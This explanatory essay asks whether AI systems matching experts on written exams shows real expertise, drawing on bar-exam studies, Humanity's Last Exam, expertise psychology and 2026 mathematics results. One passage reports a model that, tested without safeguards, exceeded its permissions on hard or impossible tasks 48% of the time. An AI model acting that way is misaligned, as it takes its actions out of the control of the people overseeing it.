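# Does matching experts on written exams show that an AI system has expertise?

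## Why an exam can stand for expertise in people

Exam parity means that an AI system scores at least as well as human experts on a written test. Since 2023, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have reached it on a growing number of tests, including professional licensing exams and graduate-level science questions. Developers and journalists now often describe these systems as experts. When people call someone an expert, they have in mind a bundle of competences that goes well beyond giving correct answers: an expert knows the subject, works reliably, has a sense of the limits of their knowledge, can do the practical side of the job, catches mistakes, sees what the real problem is and can carry a long project through.

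No written exam tests everything that expertise involves. When a person passes a demanding exam, employers and clients infer the rest, often with good reason. Whether they can do the same with an AI system is an open question with practical consequences. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reported that six models tested on everyday tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI all fell short of its standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

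### From the exam to the person

The American bar exam is an example of how people infer expertise from an exam. Nearly all US jurisdictions require people to pass a bar exam before they can practise law (Bommarito and Katz, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, 2022). Most candidates prepare for weeks or months, and about one in five still fail at the first attempt. In the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use, candidates have six hours to answer 200 multiple-choice questions, three hours to write six essays, and three hours to complete two practical writing tasks for which the examiners supply the legal materials. The exam doesn't show whether a candidate meets deadlines, spots a wrong date in a colleague's contract or can keep a lawsuit in order for two years, but clients assume that a lawyer can do these things.

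Using an exam to measure knowledge relies on sampling. The exam asks a few hundred of the many thousands of possible questions in a field. If the examiners choose questions from across the field and candidates cannot predict which ones will appear, someone who gets 80% of them right would probably get about 80% of the unasked ones right too.

An exam can stand for the other traits because of what candidates go through before they take it. Law graduates have taken similar courses. Doctors combine their licensing exams with years of supervised hospital work. During that time teachers and supervisors send back careless drafts, ask awkward questions and watch how a trainee behaves when a case goes wrong, so trainees develop much of the rest of their expertise while they gain the knowledge. People who cannot finish long pieces of work also tend to drop out before the last exam, so those who sit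 it have already been selected for traits that the exam itself does not test. A good score is therefore partly a sign that someone has been through this training and selection. How strongly it predicts later practice is disputed even for people, and professions seldom rely on it alone.

### Measurement terms and a worked example

Testing specialists use the word "construct" for the ability an exam is meant to measure. For the bar exam, the construct is roughly the ability to solve legal problems, and the score is only evidence of that ability. Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score, so it can differ between uses of the same exam. A pass may be good evidence that someone knows enough law to start practising but poor evidence that they would make a good judge. Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome that matters outside the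 test, such as supervisors' ratings of a lawyer's work five years later.

Researchers usually express such a prediction as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures move together. A correlation of 1 means that a person's position on one measure determines their position on the other, while 0 means that people who score high on one score no higher or lower on the other, on average.

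Suppose that among law graduates exam scores correlate at 0.5 with a trait that the exam does not test, say skill at finding errors in a draft. (The figure is only an illustration.) Distances from the average come in standard deviations, a unit of spread: when scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average, and only about 2% lie more than two above it. Take a candidate whose exam score is two standard deviations above average. The best estimate of that person's skill at finding errors is

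expected trait = correlation × exam score = 0.5 × 2 = 1

or one standard deviation above average. Candidates with the same exam score scatter around this estimate, with a spread of

√(1 − 0.5²) = √0.75 ≈ 0.87

If both measures follow a bell curve, the candidate has about an 88% chance of being better than average at finding errors, but only about a 12% chance of being as outstanding at it as in the exam. The exam score raises the estimate of the candidate's skill considerably but narrows the uncertainty very little, since the spread would have been 1 without any exam result. With a stronger correlation of 0.8, the same candidate's expected skill rises to 1.6 and the spread falls to 0.6.

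Inferring expertise from exam scores relies on a correlation that may hold only in the population where it was measured. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. A teacher who knew only shoe sizes could make useful guesses about which children read well, but not about which adults do.

A language model does not belong to the population of law graduates, because it has not attended their seminars or spent a first year practicing under supervision. Even if it scores two standard deviations above the average graduate, the formula cannot be used to estimate its skill at finding errors, which could be excellent or very poor. Estimating that skill requires either measuring it directly or showing that the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in models as in people, a condition known as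 measurement invariance.

### How AI systems came to be called experts

Comparing AI systems with professionals became common with the bar exam. In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a complete practice version of the multiple-choice part. It answered 50.3% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and reached the passing rate in two subjects, Evidence and Torts. They expected a language model to pass that part in the near future, and one did about three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that its next model, GPT-4, scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam. This put it around the 90th percentile of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had been around the 10th.

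The bar exam was one of about thirty exams in the report, and the results were uneven. GPT-4 reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, the American test for admission to graduate school, but only about the 54th on the writing part. It scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a college-level English literature exam for school pupils. It got 77% on the theory section of the Advanced Sommelier exam, but human candidates must also taste and serve wine. The report's opening summary described GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

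Martínez (2024) soon challenged the bar exam percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, finding no official source for it. The figure was consistent with a score chart from a February sitting in Illinois, but most people who sit in February have already failed in July, and repeat candidates score much lower. The same score was at about the 68th percentile among July candidates and about the 62nd among people taking the exam for the first time. Among those who passed, the paper puts it at the 45th or the 48th, and at only the 15th on the written half. The original researchers rejected the conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Their university, Illinois Tech, had presented the written work as a strength, stressing in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* that the model had sat the essays and the performance test as well as the multiple-choice questions.

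Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score and questioned how the researchers had graded the essays, but mainly disputed whom GPT-4 should be compared with. If the claim is that GPT-4 matched lawyers, the model should be compared with people who qualified as lawyers. Among them, it scored near the middle overall and near the bottom in writing, a much weaker match than the headline suggested.

*Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, raised the further objection that GPT-4 may have relied on memory, because it had presumably seen every earlier bar question, with its answer, during training. OpenAI had checked for such overlap by rescoring each exam without the questions found in the model's training data, and it published the lower of the two scores. This deals reasonably well with copied questions, but less well with Martínez's point that a model trained on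 a huge body of text in effect takes the exam open-book, while human candidates do not.

By 2024, the standard of comparison had moved from the licensing exam to the doctorate. GPQA is a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions that people with a PhD in the field can mostly answer but outsiders mostly cannot, even with a search engine. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer its hardest part, GPQA Diamond, and announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that its model o1 had beaten them. The experts scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%, according to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. o1's results varied widely by subject. On a single attempt, it got about 93% of the physics questions right and about 65% of the chemistry questions. OpenAI added that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all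 respects", only more proficient at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

The most widely quoted lines from the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 included no such reservation, and they moved from comparing test scores to describing a kind of person. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student, and said that GPT-5 felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert" in any topic, as quoted in BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*.

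### Humanity's Last Exam

As models approached full marks on older tests, researchers wrote harder ones. The best known is Humanity's Last Exam. In a paper of the same name, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and a closed-ended question has one definite answer that a marker can check. The first version had 3,000 questions, and every model the researchers tested scored below 10%.

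A year later, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) described a version of the exam with 2,500 public questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which appeared in *Nature*. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed, with a $500,000 prize pool and co-authorship as incentives. Contributors first tested each proposed question on several leading models, and the organisers rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the contributors improve these, and the organisers and expert reviewers made the final choice. The organisers also kept back a private set to detect models that had been fitted too closely to the public one. Mathematics accounts for 41% of the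 exam. One biology question is how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone in a hummingbird's tail muscles. Answers had to be short and easy to check, and the rules excluded open-ended questions and matters of interpretation.

This procedure made the exam very hard for the models of the time, which partly explains the low early scores, as the paper acknowledges. The procedure did not select questions for their resemblance to a specialist's daily work. The human standard is also looser than in the bar exam or GPQA. The paper's main results compare models with one another, and the experts' main role was to write and review the questions. No single person could be an expert in all of the exam's more than one hundred subjects.

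Scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) have risen quickly. In the *Nature* paper, GPT-4o got 2.7% and GPT-5 got 25.3%. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 53% by mid-2026, the highest result up to then, although it refused to answer 9% of the questions. It also scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, with a second model answering the questions it refused. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has since moved both exams to its list of legacy evaluations. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm now uses a selection of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond, which counts for 10% of its overall index, alongside tests of coding and office work.

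Humanity's Last Exam states that high accuracy on its questions would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, along with cutting-edge scientific knowledge. It adds that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or artificial general intelligence, because the exam sets structured academic problems and leaves out open-ended research and creative problem-solving. In testing terms, the paper claims validity for one interpretation of the score but not for a broader one. It also reports that models asked to rate their confidence in each answer were often sure of wrong ones.

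### The traits at issue

The broader interpretation needs evidence about each part of the bundle:

- Knowledge: having the facts and methods of a field and applying them to questions with a settled answer, which is what written exams test most directly.
- Reliability: getting a task right every time, including when someone rewords it or changes an unimportant detail.
- Calibration: matching confidence to actual success, so that answers given with 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time.
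- Practical skill: doing the work of a field, including the parts that practitioners cannot fully put into words.
- Error detection: finding mistakes, one's own among them, and correcting them without spoiling what was right.
- Problem formulation: noticing that a question lacks information or rests on a false premise, and asking a better one.
- Sustained work: keeping a project on course for days or weeks, through setbacks and changes of plan.

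## What human expertise consists of besides stated knowledge

A man of 62 tells his doctor that he has felt tired for two months. She asks about his sleep and his mood, and learns that he now has to stop halfway up the stairs. He looks pale, so she orders blood tests, which show that he is anaemic because he lacks iron. Iron tablets would probably restore his blood count, but in a man of his age a lack of iron often comes from slow bleeding in the gut, and sometimes the cause is bowel cancer. She refers him for a colonoscopy, checks a few weeks later that he has had it, and tests his blood again.

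The medical facts in this invented case are in any textbook. Psychologists have spent decades studying what someone like this doctor has besides these facts, mostly by giving experts and beginners the same task and comparing how they approach it.

### Recognising patterns

The best-known experiment used chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones. He also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this memory test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. They took some positions from real games and made others by placing the pieces at random.

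The master placed about 16 pieces correctly after one look at real middle-game chess positions with 24 to 26 pieces, while the club player placed eight and the beginner four. The master did not simply have a better memory, because the advantage disappeared on random boards, where all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

In Chase and Simon's explanation, people can hold only a few items in short-term memory, but an item can be a whole group of chess pieces, which they called a chunk. A beginner who sees a king, a rook and three pawns has five things to remember, while a master who has seen that defensive formation many times remembers it as one. With room for five chunks of four or five pieces each, a master can remember 20 pieces or more.

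Chase and Simon timed the players as they put pieces down, to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other were usually related; for example, one defended the other, or they stood side by side. Pieces placed after longer pauses were related about as often as they would be by chance. The master's first chunk in the middle-game positions averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the club player and 2.4 for the beginner.

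One prediction failed. If everyone has the same short-term memory, all three players should have recalled about the same number of chunks, but the master averaged 7.7 and the others fewer than six. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might group chunks into larger structures, or fill gaps from his general knowledge of chess. The study also had only three players, and in most later experiments stronger players remembered somewhat more than weaker ones even on random boards. Later experiments have also found that stronger players have a much larger advantage on real positions.

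The doctor may recognise tiredness, breathlessness and pallor as a single pattern, anaemia, before she has finished asking questions. This ability is specific to her field, as the chess master's is to chess. Researchers in medical education spent years looking for a general problem-solving skill that good doctors could apply to any case, but they failed to find one, according to *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of that search.

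### Seeing what kind of problem it is

Recognising a pattern helps only if it is the one that matters. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced physics PhD students (the experts) and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Both groups sorted the problems by how similar their solutions would be, without pencil and paper to work the solutions out first.

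The experts sorted the problems into 8.4 groups on average and the undergraduates into 8.6, and both made nearly the same groups as before when they sorted a second time. But the undergraduates grouped problems by the objects in them, such as "rotational things" or blocks on inclined planes, while the experts grouped them by the law of physics that would solve them, such as conservation of energy, even when the problems looked quite different. The experts also took longer over the first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates. Chi and colleagues thought this might be because finding the underlying law takes more work than noticing the objects.

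A second study used 20 problems in which the objects described did not indicate which physical law was needed. Two of the problems differed only in the final question, which changed the law needed. An undergraduate who had taken one mechanics course sorted the problems entirely by surface features. He labelled two "Conservation of Energy" because their wording mentioned energy, although both required conservation of momentum. A physics professor sorted all but one of the problems by the intended law.

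Later researchers have found the contrast less clear-cut. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer report in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* that attempts to repeat the study frequently fail because the result depends heavily on the choice of problems. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh used some of the original problems with three introductory classes and got results that contrasted with the original ones. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people whether two problems would have similar solutions. The experts relied mainly on the underlying physics but still did clearly worse when surface similarities got in the way. Experts and novices therefore differ in degree, and a badly chosen set of problems can hide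 the difference.

A medical student might group the tired man with other tired patients and think of insomnia or depression, but the doctor groups him with people who may be losing blood, few of whom come in complaining of bleeding.

### Practice and feedback

In 1993 the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues proposed that people reach this level through what they called deliberate practice. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) sets out its criteria. A qualified teacher works with one learner and sets a goal the learner can keep in mind. The exercise gives immediate feedback, and the learner repeats it, getting closer to the goal. A violinist, for example, compares the sound she has just made with the sound she wants and works on the difference. Playing for fun or simply doing one's job does not count.

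The original evidence came from 30 violin students in West Berlin, in three groups of ten. By their own estimates, the students whom teachers considered potential international soloists had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours by age 18, compared with 5,301 hours for good students and 3,420 for future music teachers. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 students in Cleveland, using interviewers who did not know which group a student belonged to. The least accomplished group had again practised least, averaging 4,558 hours. But the best violinists had practised no more than the good ones. They averaged 8,224 hours, compared with 9,844 for the good violinists, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

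Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, accept that nobody becomes an expert without training, but dispute how far practice explains why some people end up better than others. Across 88 studies, practice explained 14% of the variance in performance, a correlation of about 0.37. The share was 24% in games, 23% in music and 20% in sports, but only 5% in education and 1% in professions. Players surveyed at one Buenos Aires chess club reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice before they became masters.

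Ericsson and Harwell answer that most of these studies did not measure deliberate practice. They removed the studies that failed their criteria and put the share at 29%, or 61% after correcting for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues object that the criteria keep changing. Ericsson did not always require a teacher to design the practice, and in an earlier reply he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own that he had once used as support.

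Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* that much of the older research also dealt with young performers below the top level. According to RPTU's *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, their review found that world-class performers had practised more disciplines than those just below them and had improved more gradually in their early years.

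Hours of practice are therefore a weak predictor of how good a professional is. Feedback still matters in medicine, because a doctor often has to seek it out. A doctor who prescribed iron tablets and never saw the patient again would count the case as a success even if it wasn't one.

### From rules to intuition

The brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, an engineer and a philosopher at Berkeley, described how the experience of doing a task changes as people improve. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, took pilots as one of their examples:

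- A novice follows rules about things that anyone can recognise, such as an instrument reading.
- A competent pilot recognises recurring situations, such as coming in too high, and knows guidelines for correcting them.
- A proficient pilot sees the whole situation in the light of a goal, so that some details stand out and others drop away, but still reasons about what to do.
- An expert no longer needs to reason, because the situation brings the right action to mind.
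- A master has moments of complete absorption, and stops monitoring the performance.

The model became popular in medical training. According to *Skill progression models in emergency medicine training*, it is the most cited framework for teaching emergency procedures, although it gives no concrete guidance on how closely to supervise people at each stage.

Its evidence is weaker than its popularity suggests. The brothers drew on interviews with pilots, flying manuals, a first-hand account of learning to improvise jazz, and de Groot's work on chess. They distrusted laboratory experiments, citing research in which judges followed published guidelines in the laboratory but in court relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. That is a fair reason to be wary of experiments, but it does not show that people describe their own skill accurately. Ericsson and Harwell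 hold that experts keep refining their control of what they do instead of letting it become automatic, and that they can say what they are thinking while they plan and evaluate. The slow first sort by Chi's physicists is also evidence against the idea that expert judgement is always immediate.

Both sides may be partly right about the doctor. She probably recognises anaemia at once, but she may well have to think deliberately before deciding to look for bleeding.

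### Routine and adaptive experts

Some people become fast and accurate without understanding why their methods work. *Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) calls them routine experts. Adaptive experts understand what they are dealing with, so they can explain a procedure, judge whether a variation of it would work, and change it when circumstances change. Both kinds of expert may perform equally well while conditions stay the same.

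Hatano and Inagaki's example of routine expertise is skill with the abacus. The best abacus users learn to calculate on an imagined abacus instead of a real one. They could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards, but their memory for letters or the names of fruit was no better than anyone else's.

Hatano and Inagaki suggested that three things influence which kind of expert a person becomes. The first is how much the conditions of the work vary. A traditional farmer has to cope with different weather every year and learns a lot about plants in the process, while someone who grows flowers in a controlled greenhouse can succeed for years by following instructions. The second is how much depends on the result, since people experiment less when they want a reward. When Hatano and Inagaki asked students to translate a letter from English into Japanese, those who expected an evaluation looked up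 more words and took longer, but did less to bring out meanings that a reader would have to infer. The third is whether the people around them value understanding or only speed. Hatano and Inagaki also warned that schools that put too much weight on right answers may keep pupils from becoming adaptive experts. They presented these ideas as speculation, with little direct evidence.

In medicine, the distinction matters in a minority of cases. According to *Surpassing Ourselves*, a book on expertise, doctors often remark that most of their patients need only routine care and that perhaps five or ten percent are a real challenge. A routine expert would send the tired man for a colonoscopy because the guideline requires it. If his heart were too weak for the procedure, someone would have to work out what the test was for and how else to find the bleeding.

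### How experts monitor themselves

Experts also monitor their own work. A violinist compares the sound she makes with the sound she intended, and she needs a clear idea of the right sound to hear a mistake.

Noticing that a problem is odd also relies on stored knowledge. In an interview after the chess experiment, the master said that positions which looked "unreasonable" had troubled him, and complained that he couldn't get the sense of a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces. He could tell when a position was strange because he knew what sensible ones look like.

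Chi and colleagues asked two physicists and two undergraduates to think aloud about how they would approach each physics problem. One of the physicists had a first idea of the governing law after reading about a fifth of the text, on average. She then used the rest to confirm or reject it, which is close to checking her work as she went. For conservation of energy, she looked for a clear state before and after, and for the absence of forces such as friction that dissipate energy. The undergraduates either described their approach in very general terms or started on the equations.

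In a separate task, eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them decide how difficult a problem was. The experts circled fewer words, nearly always ones that the novices had chosen too. The experts seem to judge difficulty from fewer cues, but their judgements may still be wrong, and experts in many fields judge their own accuracy poorly.

The doctor's monitoring continues after the diagnosis. Suppose the man's blood count recovers but he still has to stop for breath on the stairs. If she is checking her own conclusion, she will see that anaemia no longer explains his breathlessness and examine his heart and lungs.

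### What a written question can register

An examiner could turn the case into a multiple-choice question by describing a 62-year-old man with two months of tiredness and breathlessness, giving the blood results that show iron deficiency, and asking for the best next investigation. The right answer would be a colonoscopy, and the wrong ones might include a sleep study and a depression questionnaire.

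The examiner has already done much of the doctor's work before the candidate reads the question. *Steps to improve the teaching of clinical reasoning in dermatology* lists seven tasks in clinical reasoning, from gathering information and forming hypotheses to justifying a diagnosis and planning treatment. In this question, the examiner has gathered the information, left out irrelevant details and made sure that one of the options is correct. The candidate still has to recognize that the case is about blood loss. The question tests this only if its wrong answers would tempt someone who judges by surface details, much as the physics sorting task depended on the choice of problems.

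Miller's pyramid, a scheme used in medical education, separates four levels of competence: knowing, knowing how, showing how and doing. Written questions test the first two. Good examiners can make them test more, for instance by asking for a confidence rating or by including cases that have no correct option. But written questions mostly cannot test hands-on skill, part of which is tacit knowledge that doctors cannot fully put into words.

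| Component | The doctor and her patient | What a fixed-answer question can register | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | Connects tiredness, breathlessness and pallor | Recognition from a written description | Picking out the signs in a real patient |
| Seeing the underlying problem | Treats the case as possible blood loss | The right choice among tempting wrong ones | Whether the candidate reasoned or remembered the answer |
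| Practical skill | Examines him and draws out what he plays down | Knowledge of what to look for | The examination and the conversation |
| Judging the whole situation | Decides which details matter | How the candidate weighs the facts supplied | Finding the relevant facts |
| Adaptive expertise | Finds another way if he cannot have a colonoscopy | The answer to one unfamiliar case | Changing the plan as circumstances change |
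| Noticing that something is odd | Sees that anaemia no longer explains his breathlessness | An oddity that the examiner planted and gives marks for | Oddities that nobody has pointed to |
| Judging difficulty and one's own limits | Knows when to call in a specialist | Confidence, if the examiner asks for it | Whether she would ask for help unprompted |
| Checking and follow-up | Makes sure he had the test and repeats the blood count | Knowledge that follow-up is necessary | Remembering to do it weeks later |

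## The case that exam parity is good evidence of expertise

The written question about the tired man left out much of what his doctor did, but an exam can be evidence of abilities it doesn't test. If most expert abilities depend on knowledge and reasoning, or if they all improve together as models improve, a high score is a reason to expect the untested abilities too.

### A strong claim and a modest one

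People who treat exam results as evidence of expertise may be making the strong claim that a system that matches experts on exams has all the other traits of an expert, or the modest claim that its score makes those traits more likely.

Sam Altman came close to the strong claim when he likened GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any topic. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its September 2026 model, OpenAI reported a near-perfect score on a mathematics exam and claimed "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in demanding professional work. According to press reports cited by 李 (2026) in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on a conference call that Astra might be the start of the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. OpenAI also published results on computer use and office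 tasks, so even these statements do not rest on exams alone.

Some sources defend the modest claim more carefully. *Humanity's Last Exam* limits its interpretation of a high score to closed-ended questions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes recent mathematical results as "an existence proof" that AI can contribute to research, and adds that several questions remain. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", a term that allows for general ability with gaps.

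A little probability shows how far apart the two claims are. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, and an exam pass changes them like this:

odds after the pass = odds before × (pass rate of models with the trait ÷ pass rate of models without it)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 20% chance of being good at catching errors. If 90% of models with that skill pass the exam and 30% of those without it do, a pass raises the chance to 43%. That increase is enough to support the modest claim, but the strong claim would require that models without the skill never pass. If the exam becomes so easy that all the skilled models and 90% of the others pass, a pass raises the chance only from 20% to 22%.

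### Why a score might predict other abilities

Most of the traits that exams do not test depend partly on knowledge. Without it, the doctor could not have suspected bleeding or noticed when her diagnosis stopped fitting. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research showing that in people, general intelligence, the statistical dimension that many mental tests share, strongly predicts job performance across occupations.

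This argument is stronger for ruling out expertise than for establishing it. A system that fails the exam is very unlikely to be an expert, because it lacks something that nearly all expert work requires, while one that passes has met that requirement but may still fail to meet another.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single general factor across ten benchmarks and 156 models. If one underlying capability produces all these scores, a high score on a chemistry exam is indirect evidence of that capability, and so of abilities that nobody has tested yet. Exam performance and the other abilities that make up expertise would then go together in models for a reason that does not depend on law school or hospital training.

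The top AI systems score fairly similarly across fields. On Epoch's index of AI capabilities, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

A test in October 2026 fits the argument less well. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gave five AI systems ten research problems whose solutions the organisers already knew. One system used Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In May, Epoch had estimated that such models were about four months behind the leaders on general benchmarks. But First Proof (2026) reported that every solution from the Kimi system contained major errors, and that reviewers judged the system generally less capable than the best model of December 2025, ten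 months earlier. The gap in research mathematics was much larger than general benchmarks had suggested.

Defenders can also point out that weaknesses outside the exams have shrunk. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood complained that an earlier AI proof used ideas very similar to published ones without credit, which would be "professional malpractice" in a human who knew those results. By October, First Proof's reviewers found that leading models cited earlier work substantially better, although only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. Some people expect models to become more reliable in the same way as they become more capable. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between solving simple tasks at least once and solving them every time was 8 to 20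 points for the five best models and as much as 80 for others.

The largest improvement OpenAI reports is in staying within the limits of a task. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

That result supports the view that developers can close such gaps, but it counts against the strong claim. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 83% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, the mathematics exam that Astra later nearly completed. Anyone who had inferred sound professional judgement from Sol's score would have been wrong about half the time on this test. If developers have to train for a trait separately, buyers need to know whether they did, which they can't learn from an exam score.

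### From exam questions to open problems

The most impressive argument comes from mathematics, where AI systems went from exam questions to problems that no human had solved. In 2024 Epoch and more than 60 mathematicians wrote FrontierMath, a set of original, unpublished problems. Leading models at first solved fewer than 2% of them. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 harder problems. The mathematicians who wrote them, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent weeks on a piece of research and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. The best model scored about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

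Fourteen months later Astra scored 97.6%, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. By then Epoch had corrected 12 of the problems and removed seven, after OpenAI found more errors than expected. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning AI had solved every remaining problem at least once. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

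AI systems began solving open problems before the exam was finished. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous claim by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It was a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics. The company had been trying it on a collection of Erdős problems and had not singled out this one. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

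Later results show how little help a model may need once it has a problem to work on. The local smoothing conjecture of 1991 says, roughly, that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time. Human mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, OpenAI's model produced a proof for all dimensions on 18 October 2026, built around a new auxiliary equation. A version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, followed a day later. OpenAI then consulted outside experts, who advised on how to share the result.

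In December an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem. The question is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, a kind of infinite-dimensional space, must map some smaller part of that space into itself. The model constructed an operator that does not. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof, ran it through three separate checking programs and confirmed that the formal statement matched the original problem (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

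People played a larger part in some of the other successes. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars running about 10,000 AI agents on a prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and began only after hearing rumours that others had solved two such problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether the company had learned of a promising direction from his work with an Anthropic researcher. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the subject of ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), came from a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude.

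In all these cases, mathematicians had already stated the problem precisely and judged it worth solving. The models could solve such problems at a level that few or no living mathematicians had reached, but these results don't show whether the models could have come up with the problems.

### How well the exam predicted the research

Announced successes are a poor basis for estimating how well exam scores predict research ability because, as the mathematician Terence Tao said in a 2026 lecture, "Successes are announced and failures are not." In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to avoid this bias by testing models on 68 Erdős problems that were all still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, chose the 68 for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to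 produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean without human help.

Although Astra had nearly completed the hardest exam, it solved only two of the 68 open problems, or 3%. The other four models solved none. The test may understate Astra's ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Bloom also chose exceptionally hard problems, and most professional mathematicians would presumably solve none of them in three days.

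*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a large release by OpenAI that month. The solutions in that release came from an unreleased internal model, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The local smoothing and invariant subspace proofs also came from internal models. The published exam scores are mostly for models that the public can use, so linking exam scores to research results often means linking one model to a stronger, related one. That link is good evidence about where the technology is heading, but weaker evidence about what a customer gets from a model with a given score.

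The October release also gave outsiders a rough success rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried. Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't easily tell how much people steered the model on the rest.

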